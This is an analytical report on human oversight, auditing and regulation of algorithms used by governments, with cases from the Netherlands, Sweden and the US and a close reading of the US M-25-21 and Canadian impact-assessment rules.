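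The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The claim that oversight is insufficient seems right, at least for quick choices between short profiles. Whether it perpetuates discrimination depends on the alternative. Oversight looks helpful compared with full automation, because the generic models strongly favoured men and professionals who departed from their advice this often probably discriminated less than the models would have alone. It looks inadequate if the alternative is not buying the system, because these professionals discriminated against women more than colleagues who had no AI.

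None of these experiments involved officials who check text from a language model. Those officials have to find a false sentence in a fluent draft letter, or notice that something is missing, whereas a reviewer of a risk score has a number to agree or disagree with. An article in The Parliament Magazine mostly argues that oversight often fails, but it counts it as a success that millions of users have easily spotted factual errors from systems like ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because nobody can count the errors that users read and believed.

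### What override rates can and can't show

Agencies usually know how often staff override a system, and a very low rate looks like rubber-stamping. Polish job centres used to sort unemployed people into three groups by computer, and staff changed the result in fewer than 1 case in 100. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again, and officers have kept its rating in about 95% of cases.

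These override rates are worrying, but they don't prove that reviewers defer to the system. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, perfect reviewers will override it in 1% of cases, but so might bad reviewers who pick the wrong ones. Staff who enter the information can also influence the result before review by choosing answers that produce the rating they think is right, and these adjustments never appear as overrides. Interpreting the Polish figure would require knowing how many people the computer had put in the wrong group.

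High override rates are no more reassuring than low ones. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often went against the AI's advice, but oversight still didn't prevent discrimination. Call handlers in Copenhagen hardly relied on the cardiac-arrest model, although it recognised more arrests than they did.

Comparing how often staff override the system when it is wrong with how often they do so when it is right is a much better measure of their judgement than either rate alone. Researchers could make this comparison in the Allegheny study because they recalculated the scores. Staff declined to investigate 43% of the cases with a mistaken "mandatory" label, nine percentage points more than the 34% for all cases with that label.

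### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks governments trust human oversight without having checked that it works. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. It finds that people can't reliably provide this oversight, and that the policies make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable.

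The second flaw implies that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. Suppose a city wants to use a risk score that critics consider inaccurate. If the score alone determined the outcome, the city would have to defend its accuracy. If an official has to approve each result, the city can answer that the score is only advice and a person makes the decision. When the official nearly always agrees, the score has much the same effect as it would alone, but the city has avoided having to defend it. The official may also be blamed when something goes wrong.

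Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports its proposed kind of oversight, and the public could review its case. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommends that agencies use human overseers only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in the case at hand. In one of the experiments behind this advice, participants could not identify and improve incorrect algorithmic recommendations.

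Allegheny provides evidence for human oversight, because staff there caught errors that an automatic process would have let through. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that full automation is risky and that staff need real freedom to disagree. This doesn't refute Green, who doesn't recommend automation either. The Allegheny staff were experienced, had full access to the records and were dealing with an easily visible fault. Their success is a reason to find out whether another office has the same advantages, but it doesn't show that a reviewer in any office will help.

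A more practical objection is that proving reviewers catch errors is expensive, and the proof goes out of date. Reviewers who do well in a spring trial may do worse in autumn with twice the caseload, and a small council can't run an experiment for every tool it buys. The amount of proof required could reasonably depend on the potential harm. An agency that wants to use a model in decisions about taking children into care should have to test its reviewers properly, while occasional checks could be enough for an agency that uses one to sort incoming post.

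An agency also has to decide what standard reviewers must meet. Demanding near-perfect review of a new system would be odd when few offices have ever tested their existing process. The fairest comparison seems to be between staff using the system and staff working alone on the same kind of case. The choice matters because, in the experiments on discrimination, the generic model's overseers would pass a comparison with the model but not with unaided colleagues.

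Besides catching errors, officials can listen to the affected person's explanation, use their legal discretion and take responsibility for the outcome. These may be good reasons to keep human review even if it does not reduce errors. An agency that keeps reviewers for these reasons should say so, and should not also present them as a safeguard against mistakes.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

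Explaining the system's advice to the people reviewing it has done little to improve their review. Selten and colleagues found that explanations had no effect on police officers' trust in the recommendations. The article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment could see how each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade, but still discriminated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have helped Allegheny's staff spot the fault, but might also have discouraged them from looking at the original records.

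Staff can also decide each case before they see the advice. Laboratory experiments suggest that this reduces over-reliance, although people tend to dislike it. It is less clear that it would help against selective adherence, because officials who have made up their minds may accept the advice only when it agrees with them. Deciding first also removes most of the time savings, since staff have to work through every case themselves. An agency could require it for a random sample of cases and the most serious ones. DWP's practice of hiding the advice altogether goes further, but its case workers can't use anything the model has detected.

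Planted test cases mainly serve to measure how well review works. The agency slips cases with known answers into reviewers' normal work and removes them before they affect anyone. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into scans of real bags. If an agency plants 100 wrong decisions and reviewers catch 30, it can be fairly sure that they catch between about 20% and 40% of such errors. It also learns which errors they miss, and it can't get that information from an override rate.

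Planted cases are a poor way to measure wrongful overturning. An office would need more than 4,000 planted correct decisions to distinguish a rate of 2% from the break-even rate of 1.6%. It is cheaper to have specialists re-examine the decisions that reviewers overturned. If they re-examined about 280 and found that only 44% of the original decisions had been wrong, the agency could be reasonably confident that review was adding errors. The specialists should not know what the reviewer or the model decided, because that may influence their answers.

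The evidence for limiting workloads is indirect but fairly convincing. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance. Green similarly noted that people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). At ten minutes each, 10,000 reviews take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If an agency budgets only one minute per case, reviewers will not open the file, and it would do better to have them review a tenth of the cases for ten minutes each.

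Staff who disagree with a system also need protection, though the evidence for this is thinner. In Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Allegheny staff often disagreed with the "mandatory" label even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so a small obstacle does not always stop people. Whether it does probably depends on how supervisors react.

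Many offices ask staff to justify a decision only when they depart from the system's advice, which makes agreement the easier and safer choice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they expect to account for their decisions, but officials who only have to account for disagreement may learn to avoid disagreeing. An agency could remove this incentive by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the official agreed with the system.

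If reviewers still add errors, the agency can send them only the cases in which the model's confidence is low, provided that low confidence is a good predictor of error. It can also give reviewers information that the model lacks, for instance by having them phone the applicant before deciding, or it can stop using the model for that kind of case. Dropping the reviewers and letting the model decide alone may reduce errors, but the law often restricts fully automated decisions, and the people whose cases the model gets wrong would have to discover the errors themselves.

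## What can an audit of a government AI system establish?

Auditors look at many cases together, so they can find patterns that an official reviewing single files would miss. They can also find out whether anyone at the agency is in charge of the system and whether the software works as the agency believes. A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Amsterdam built a welfare model with nearly every recommended safeguard, but still could not show that the model was fair once it screened real applicants.

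### Governance, code and outcomes

A governance audit examines how an agency manages a system: who is responsible for it, what the supplier's contract says, whether staff assessed the risks, and who can change the code. Auditors work mostly from documents and interviews, so they can cover many systems. Such an audit can establish that an agency never checked its model for bias, but not whether the model is biased.

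In an audit of code and data, auditors read the software, look at the past cases it learned from and run it on test cases. The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard stopped using a company's algorithm for detecting welfare fraud after the research institute TNO examined it. According to a minister's answers to parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the Dutch lower house, TNO found that the algorithm gave different results for the same input. TNO didn't need fraud figures to establish this. But auditors can't tell from code alone how often a model is right, because they also need to know the facts about the people it scores.

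An outcome audit compares a system's results with what investigators later learn about the people it assessed. The audit shows which people the system's mistakes affect, though not necessarily what causes those mistakes.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the national audit office, tested nine government algorithms in 2022, mainly on governance. It chose systems with a large effect on people and a high risk of misuse, so the results don't represent Dutch government as a whole. The full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), sets out criteria under four headings: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, and IT management. Ethical principles apply to all four. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important element.

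| Used by | Purpose | Result | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving test office | Judging medical fitness to drive | Passed | None |
| Fines collection agency | Matching traffic fines to addresses | Passed | None |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checking welfare payments | Passed | None |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assessing claims for COVID-19 business support | Failed | IT controls |
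| Benefits department | Assessing claims for housing benefit | Failed | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessing state pension claims | Failed | IT controls |
| Police | Forecasting where and when crime will occur | Failed | No bias check or privacy assessment |
| Migration directorate | Finding earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Weak agreements with the supplier |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checking passport photographs | Failed | No insight into the supplier's algorithm, no privacy assessment |

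Many of the failures had little to do with the complexity of the algorithms. Six organisations could not show that only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The passport office could not tell whether its photo checker still worked properly, because its contract had no clear terms about the algorithm. A better contract might have made the photo checker much less opaque.

Most of the organisations had not checked for bias, so the auditors could not rule it out. They also could not say whether the Enterprise Agency was right to refuse the businesses it did, because the agency had never analysed the differences between what businesses claimed and what it awarded. A pass meant that an organisation had taken steps against the main risks, not that the auditors had measured how often its algorithm was wrong.

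After the audit, the state secretary for digitalisation asked the departments' information and privacy officers whether the six failing algorithms could stay in use during repairs, and concluded from their assessments that they could. The officers answered a narrower question than the auditors did, but they belonged to the organisations under criticism. Some of those organisations disputed the findings, and the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

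*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer) then inventoried AI at 70 government organisations. They were using or had tested 433 systems, and had not properly assessed the risks of about half, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). For its audit of the 2025 financial year, the Algemene Rekenkamer chose algorithms at Customs and at the police, whose forecasting system had failed an audit in 2022. Returning to an audited organisation matters because a single audit can't show whether anyone acted on its findings.

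Other audit offices have begun by examining governance. In a 2025 report, the Australian National Audit Office judged the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI partly effective and found that most of the models in use had no completed data ethics assessment.

### An outcome audit, step by step

Take a benefit agency with 10,000 claimants and a model that flags some of them for a fraud investigation.

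The auditors must first define fraud, and past decisions are a poor guide. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that Rotterdam's welfare model was trained on files in which "fraud" included unintentional breaches of the rules. If investigators also judged some groups more harshly, an audit that relies on their decisions will repeat the error.

Next, the auditors check who committed fraud among the people the model flagged and a random sample of those it didn't. For simplicity, suppose they can do this for every claimant. They find that the model flagged 140 of the 200 fraudulent claimants, along with 784 honest ones. The claimants fall into two groups of 5,000. Each group has 100 fraudulent claimants, and the model flagged 70 of them.

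| | All claimants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent and flagged | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| Fraudulent but missed | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Honest but flagged | 784 | 245 | 539 |
| Honest and left alone | 9,016 | 4,655 | 4,361 |
| Share of honest people flagged | 8% | 5% | 11% |
| Share of flags that were right | 15% | 22% | 11% |

The auditors then compare the model with the alternatives. About 15% of its 924 flags were correct, compared with about 2% (18 people) if the agency had picked 924 claimants at random. The fairest comparison is with the case workers who did the job before, if anyone measured their results. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because the model classified about 92% of claimants correctly, while a model that flagged nobody would have reached about 98%.

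Finally, the auditors split the results by group. The model's false-positive rate, the share of honest people it flags, is 5% in group A and 11% in group B. Honest people in group B are therefore more than twice as likely to face an investigation, although the two groups commit fraud equally often. This difference is not visible in the overall rate of 8%. To find out why the rates differ, the auditors would have to go back to the code and the training data.

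Real audits are less certain, especially about missed fraud. If the auditors investigated 500 of the 9,076 people the model did not flag, they would expect to find about three fraudsters. If they found three, they could conclude only that the model had missed between about 10 and 160 fraudsters in total. A bigger sample would narrow the range, but the agency would have to investigate more people it had no reason to suspect.

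### When fairness measures conflict

The model in the example treats group B worse on both measures in the table. The choice is harder when groups differ in how often they break the rules.

Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 people in group A and 150 of the 5,000 in group B are committing fraud, and that the agency adjusts the model to catch 70% of fraudsters and flag 8% of honest people in each group. The model then flags 35 fraudsters and 396 honest people in group A, and 105 fraudsters and 388 honest people in group B. Only 8% of the people flagged in group A are committing fraud, compared with 21% in group B, so a flag is much weaker evidence against someone in group A.

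The agency could adjust the model until 15% of the people it flagged in each group were fraudsters. If it still caught 70% of the fraudsters, it would flag 196 honest people in group A (4%) and 588 in group B (12%). An honest person in group B would be three times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A.

The conflict follows from the arithmetic. If *p* is the share of fraudsters in a group, *t* the share of fraudsters the model flags and *f* the share of honest people it flags, then

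share of flags that are right = *t* × *p* / (*t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Suppose a model flags the same share of fraudsters in each group, and the same share of honest people. If fraud is more common in one group than another, the share of flagged people who are fraudsters must differ between those groups, unless the model never flags an honest person or never catches a fraudster.

The first version of Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, shows the same conflict in real data, according to figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

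| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice is defensible but political, and an agency that makes it after seeing the results can pick whichever measure makes its model look fairest. Auditors should ask the agency to choose a measure before it sees the results, and should report the other measures too.

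A more accurate model may reduce several kinds of bias at once, although it usually can't eliminate them all. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstate the trade-off slightly when they compare it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

### Why group data may be missing

Auditors can make these comparisons only if they know who belongs to which group. Many agencies do not record ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts its use. Auditors may also lack data on outcomes. Rotterdam refused, on privacy grounds, to give journalists data on who had committed fraud, so the journalists could test whether women received higher risk scores than men, but not whether the model was more often wrong about women.

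The rules can also conflict. The Netherlands Court of Audit criticised the police for collecting data on nationality that their forecasting system did not use, and for not checking the system for bias. The police would probably have needed that sort of data to check for bias.

Amsterdam kept the individual records, ran tests that Lighthouse Reports had designed, and sent the journalists only the totals for eight demographic splits, such as men and women or parents and non-parents. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

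Even with complete data, auditors who combine characteristics soon have too few people in each group to draw reliable conclusions. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that a model could look fair to migrants in general but treat migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, unfairly. A pilot may include only a handful of people in these smaller groups.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

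Amsterdam's case workers screen every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes unusually thorough preparation. The developers chose a type of model people can read, limited it to 15 characteristics, and left out gender, nationality and age. They consulted the city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, and measured the bias of the existing case workers. A council of benefit recipients and advocates still asked the city to stop, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

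In the first test, staff re-investigated past applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Case workers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. The city then reweighted the training cases so that errors by non-Western applicants counted for less and errors by Western applicants for more. This removed most of the gap but made matters relatively worse for full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

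The city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, it led to more investigations and was hardly better than case workers at choosing which applications to investigate. Its bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

The city gives a different account on its openresearch.amsterdam project page, where it says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Small samples could explain the inconclusive bias analysis. If the model had wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men, for instance, a gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Small samples don't explain the disagreement about performance. The accounts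 also conflict on whether case workers screened the same applications during the pilot. If the city had randomly assigned half the applications to the model and half to case workers, it could have compared their performance directly.

The alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023, and the council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city then went back to screening by case workers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The audit justified the alderman's doubts about the model but gave no reason to think the old process was fairer.

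An auditor who read only the paperwork would probably have approved Smart Check. Its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a privacy assessment, a human rights assessment, training against automation bias, and use of the Court of Audit's framework. The entry marks the system as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the current process and judges applications better than staff. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the project.

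### Several audits of one system

Rotterdam's welfare model received both a governance audit and a code audit. From 2017 to 2021 the city used the model to rank about 30,000 benefit recipients by risk, and investigated about 1,000 a year. The city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined how officials managed it. *gekleurde technologie*, the office's report, found that nobody had overall responsibility for algorithms, that the city did not evaluate whether they outperformed older methods, and that using low literacy as a variable in the model could bias the results. The city accepted all six recommendations. It paused the model in 2021 and planned to hire an algorithm expert and set up an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021).

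Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model itself and could test what the audit office had suspected. The journalists made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and ran the model on both. Since nothing else differed, any change in a person's score came from the gender variable. They repeated the test for all 315 variables. Women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch were among those who received higher scores. The city's internal documents showed that the model was only 50% better than picking people at random. The code included a bias test, which the city confirmed it had not used.

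The journalists were lucky to get the training data, which Rotterdam had refused to release but accidentally left in the code behind some charts. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities disclose far less. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, write that the model ended in 2023 and credit the journalists, although the city had already paused it after the official audit. The audit office has since examined the city's algorithms again, and its criticism was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI (deel 2)*.

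In Sweden, an official audit had less effect. The Inspectorate for Social Security, a separate state body, examined a model that the Social Insurance Agency used to select benefit claims for checks, and concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected the analysis and kept using the model. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed data from the inspectorate and reported that the model wrongly selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. The agency had refused to explain how the model worked, so the journalists relied on data that the inspectorate, as an official body, had been able to demand.

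### Who can carry out an audit?

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's own unit | Low, since managers can overrule it | Usually complete | Can stop a project if managers agree |
| Inspector general | Fairly high, though attached to one agency | Broad within that agency | Can demand records and make recommendations |
| National audit office | High, reports to parliament | Legal right to records across government | Makes recommendations but can't order changes |
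| Data protection authority | High | Can demand information about the use of personal data | Can order changes and impose fines |
| Journalists and researchers | High, but dependent on what agencies release | Whatever they obtain through requests, leaks or cooperation | Publicity |

Auditors with more independence tend to have less access. The Amsterdam developers had everything they needed for an outcome audit, but their project depended on the result. Lighthouse Reports had no such stake, but it needed more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023) and two years to get one complete model. An inspector general, such as the one who reviewed AI at the US Small Business Administration, falls between the two in both independence and access.

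Data protection authorities have the strongest powers, though only over personal data. In November 2024 the Dutch authority found that the state agency for student finance had broken the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, by using an algorithm to assess the risk of students misusing grants (DataGuidance's *AP finds DUO use of algorithms in education discriminatory*). Such a finding is a legal judgement rather than advice. But the authority may have no power over an inaccurate model that handles data lawfully, whereas a national audit office can ask whether that model is worth the money. Courts may also use an audit when someone challenges a decision.

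### When agencies withhold records

An auditor with a legal right to records may still not get them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent 18 months examining the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose teams President Trump had placed inside federal agencies. The audit covered data protection rather than AI, but an auditor of an AI system would need much the same evidence about who could see or change what.

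GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) covers six agencies. Four of them reported giving DOGE teams access to more than 23 systems but did not give GAO enough information to determine the extent of that access. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's questions about access. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that some agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information, while the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's general counsel disputed GAO's authority to do the audit. GAO replied that its right of access was clear and that it had routinely obtained such information before.

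GAO did not conclude that DOGE had misused data, but it also had no basis for concluding that the data were safe. It did make specific findings where it got records. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO reviewed the sign-in logs for the DOGE team's accounts and found no sign-ins during the period it checked. At a Treasury bureau that handles payments, GAO found that a DOGE employee had sent payment information to another agency's team without encrypting it or getting approval. GAO made six recommendations to the bureau, which had implemented none of them by September 2026.

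An agency can therefore avoid a damaging finding by withholding evidence, as long as nobody treats the refusal itself as a failure. The Netherlands Court of Audit is stricter, at least with outsourced systems. It marked organisations down when they could not provide enough evidence that their suppliers' controls worked.

### When the system changes afterwards

An audit result applies to one version of a system, used on one set of people. It can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. In the benefit agency's case, suppose the number of fraudulent claimants halves to 100, while the model still catches 70% of them and flags 8% of honest claimants. It would then flag 70 fraudulent claimants and 792 honest ones, so about 8% of its flags would be right, down from 15% at the time of the audit.

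Smart Check may have had a similar mismatch. More than half of its training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas case workers had flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold too low for real applications. That would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix, but it would not explain why the bias reversed.

Agencies should therefore record the version, threshold and period that an audit covered, and repeat at least the outcome checks when the version, the threshold or the mix of claimants changes. They can keep the cost down by investigating a small random sample of unflagged cases throughout the year, so that auditors already have some results to work with. A chatbot doesn't flag cases, so its auditors would have to check a sample of its answers against the official rules each time.

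## How do governments turn these controls into duties for their agencies?

Most governments that regulate their own use of AI do so in a similar way. The agency puts each system in a risk class, which determines the controls the system needs, such as testing, human review or an impact assessment. A named official answers for compliance, and the agency publishes an entry about the system. Sorting systems by risk saves effort, since a tool that tidies up meeting notes needs less scrutiny than a fraud model. But the agency usually has a large say in the classification, and once it decides that a system is low-risk, most of its duties disappear, often along with the information an outsider would need to question the decision. In the United States, many more systems have avoided the strict duties through classification than through formal waivers.

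### The American rules for high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21, sets the rules for US federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how agencies spend and manage, issued it to replace a similar memorandum from the Biden administration. It binds agencies but gives the public no rights, and it does not cover national security systems or software that only follows rules written by people. It would therefore not cover a federal version of the hand-coded benefit platforms that failed in Florida, Texas and California, however much harm such a platform did.

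AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can qualify even if a person oversees it. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including decisions on loans, the detection of fraud against government services, and medical diagnosis. But the presumption applies only if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for the agency's decision or action, so the agency must first decide whether it does, which is the hardest question. An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must give written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

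For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects
- train and assess the staff who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate

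The impact assessment compares the system's expected benefit with the existing process, describes the data, and considers the effects on privacy and civil rights. It also covers costs and sets dates for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The signature supports accountability in Bovens's sense because it gives an inspector or a congressional committee a specific person to question. The reviewer and the official both work for the agency that wants the system, so the reviewer is less independent than an outside auditor.

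Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Even then, the agency should let people opt out when possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable. Outside a pilot, the chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. Determining that a system isn't high-impact takes less work than a waiver and removes all seven practices.

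### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the system. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in every compliance field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Health and Human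 Services had published no update.

Other agencies reclassified their systems. The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory were no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well be right, because output from a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, but they removed the duties just as they fell due. Waivers were so rare that the clearest example FedScoop found was for a document search tool at Los Alamos, which the Department of Energy had classed as not high-impact anyway.

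*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, examines the 2025 inventory, which agencies had begun publishing in January, before the deadline. It counts 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 and finds that over 85% of the deployed ones lacked some required information about safeguards. This figure measures only what agencies recorded. An agency may have tested a system without recording it, and a completed field doesn't show that the test was any good. But OMB, Congress and the public mostly have to rely on these records.

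The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in late July, nearly four months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the border agency downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, though it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the safeguard answers for it too. The deleted answers had all read "in-progress". The department did better on other entries, explaining why a visa database was not high-impact and raising a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact. It also retired the "Hurricane Score", which had rated immigrants from one to five since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond.

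An agency that downgrades a system should keep the old entry visible beside the new one. This would cost almost nothing and let readers see whether the system itself had changed or only its label.

### When is an output "a principal basis"?

By matching names across the inventories, Brookings found 207 uses that agencies had put in the strict class in 2024. The agencies kept 175 of these in the new high-impact class and downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the system did not form the principal basis for a decision. However, OMB's wording is "a principal basis", so an output can qualify without being the only principal basis.

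The Biden administration had asked whether a system controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Under that test, 16.5% of listed uses fell in the strict class, compared with 12.3% in 2025. Part of this fall comes from a change in NASA's reporting rather than the change of wording. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, largely because it began to include research projects, and hardly any of them are high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

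The inventory also lists 110 uses that agencies initially presumed were high-impact but then determined were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is a principal basis for one. A test of whether AI is part of a decision would be harder to evade, but it would also cover a caseworker's search engine. A sensible compromise would be to ask whether the output can change what happens to a person, including whether they have to wait or face an investigation.

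Homeland Security used the narrower reading for ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that the department reasoned that the tool only produces standardised addresses, which are not a principal basis for any significant decision or action. This reasoning is plausible if officers use the addresses to post letters, but less so if the addresses determine whom they visit.

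In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal civil service, applied similar reasoning to recruitment. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) describes a memo advising agencies that AI used to write job advertisements, evaluate applicants or check files before an offer is generally not high-impact. Employment decisions are on OMB's list, but OPM argues that an official who independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result has supplied the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

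The argument works for a job advertisement, which a manager can read in full, but it is weaker for evaluating applicants. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 50 files. The official can justify the choice among those 50, but nobody has independently reviewed the other 950, whose results were based mainly on the software's output. Even a full review may not be independent, since the recruiters in the European experiment described earlier shifted towards a system's recommendations while often disagreeing with it. OPM itself reminds agencies that labelling a system high-impact does not prohibit it. Applying the label too broadly adds some testing and documentation, but if an agency applies it too narrowly, nobody has to look for bias in the systems left out.

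### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's rules depend less on a single yes-or-no judgement. The Treasury Board Secretariat introduced the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019, and it requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Das, Tessono and colleagues, *Bureaucratic Silences*, 2026). The directive includes rule-based software. It covers systems that support an administrative decision as well as those that make one, so it still applies when a person makes the final decision.

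The assessment is an online questionnaire. Staff earn risk points for answers about the project, the algorithm, the data and the effects of the decision, and mitigation points for precautions such as consultation, data checks and privacy protection. The raw score *R* is the share of possible risk points. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the questionnaire takes 15% off:

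final score = 0.85 × *R* if mitigation is at least 80%, and otherwise *R*

The final score gives one of four levels, and each level carries its own duties.

| Level | Final score | Typical effects of the decision | May the software decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Reversible and brief | Yes |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | Yes |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | No, a person makes the final decision |
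| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | No, a person makes the final decision |

A qualified expert must review any system at Level II or above. A Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

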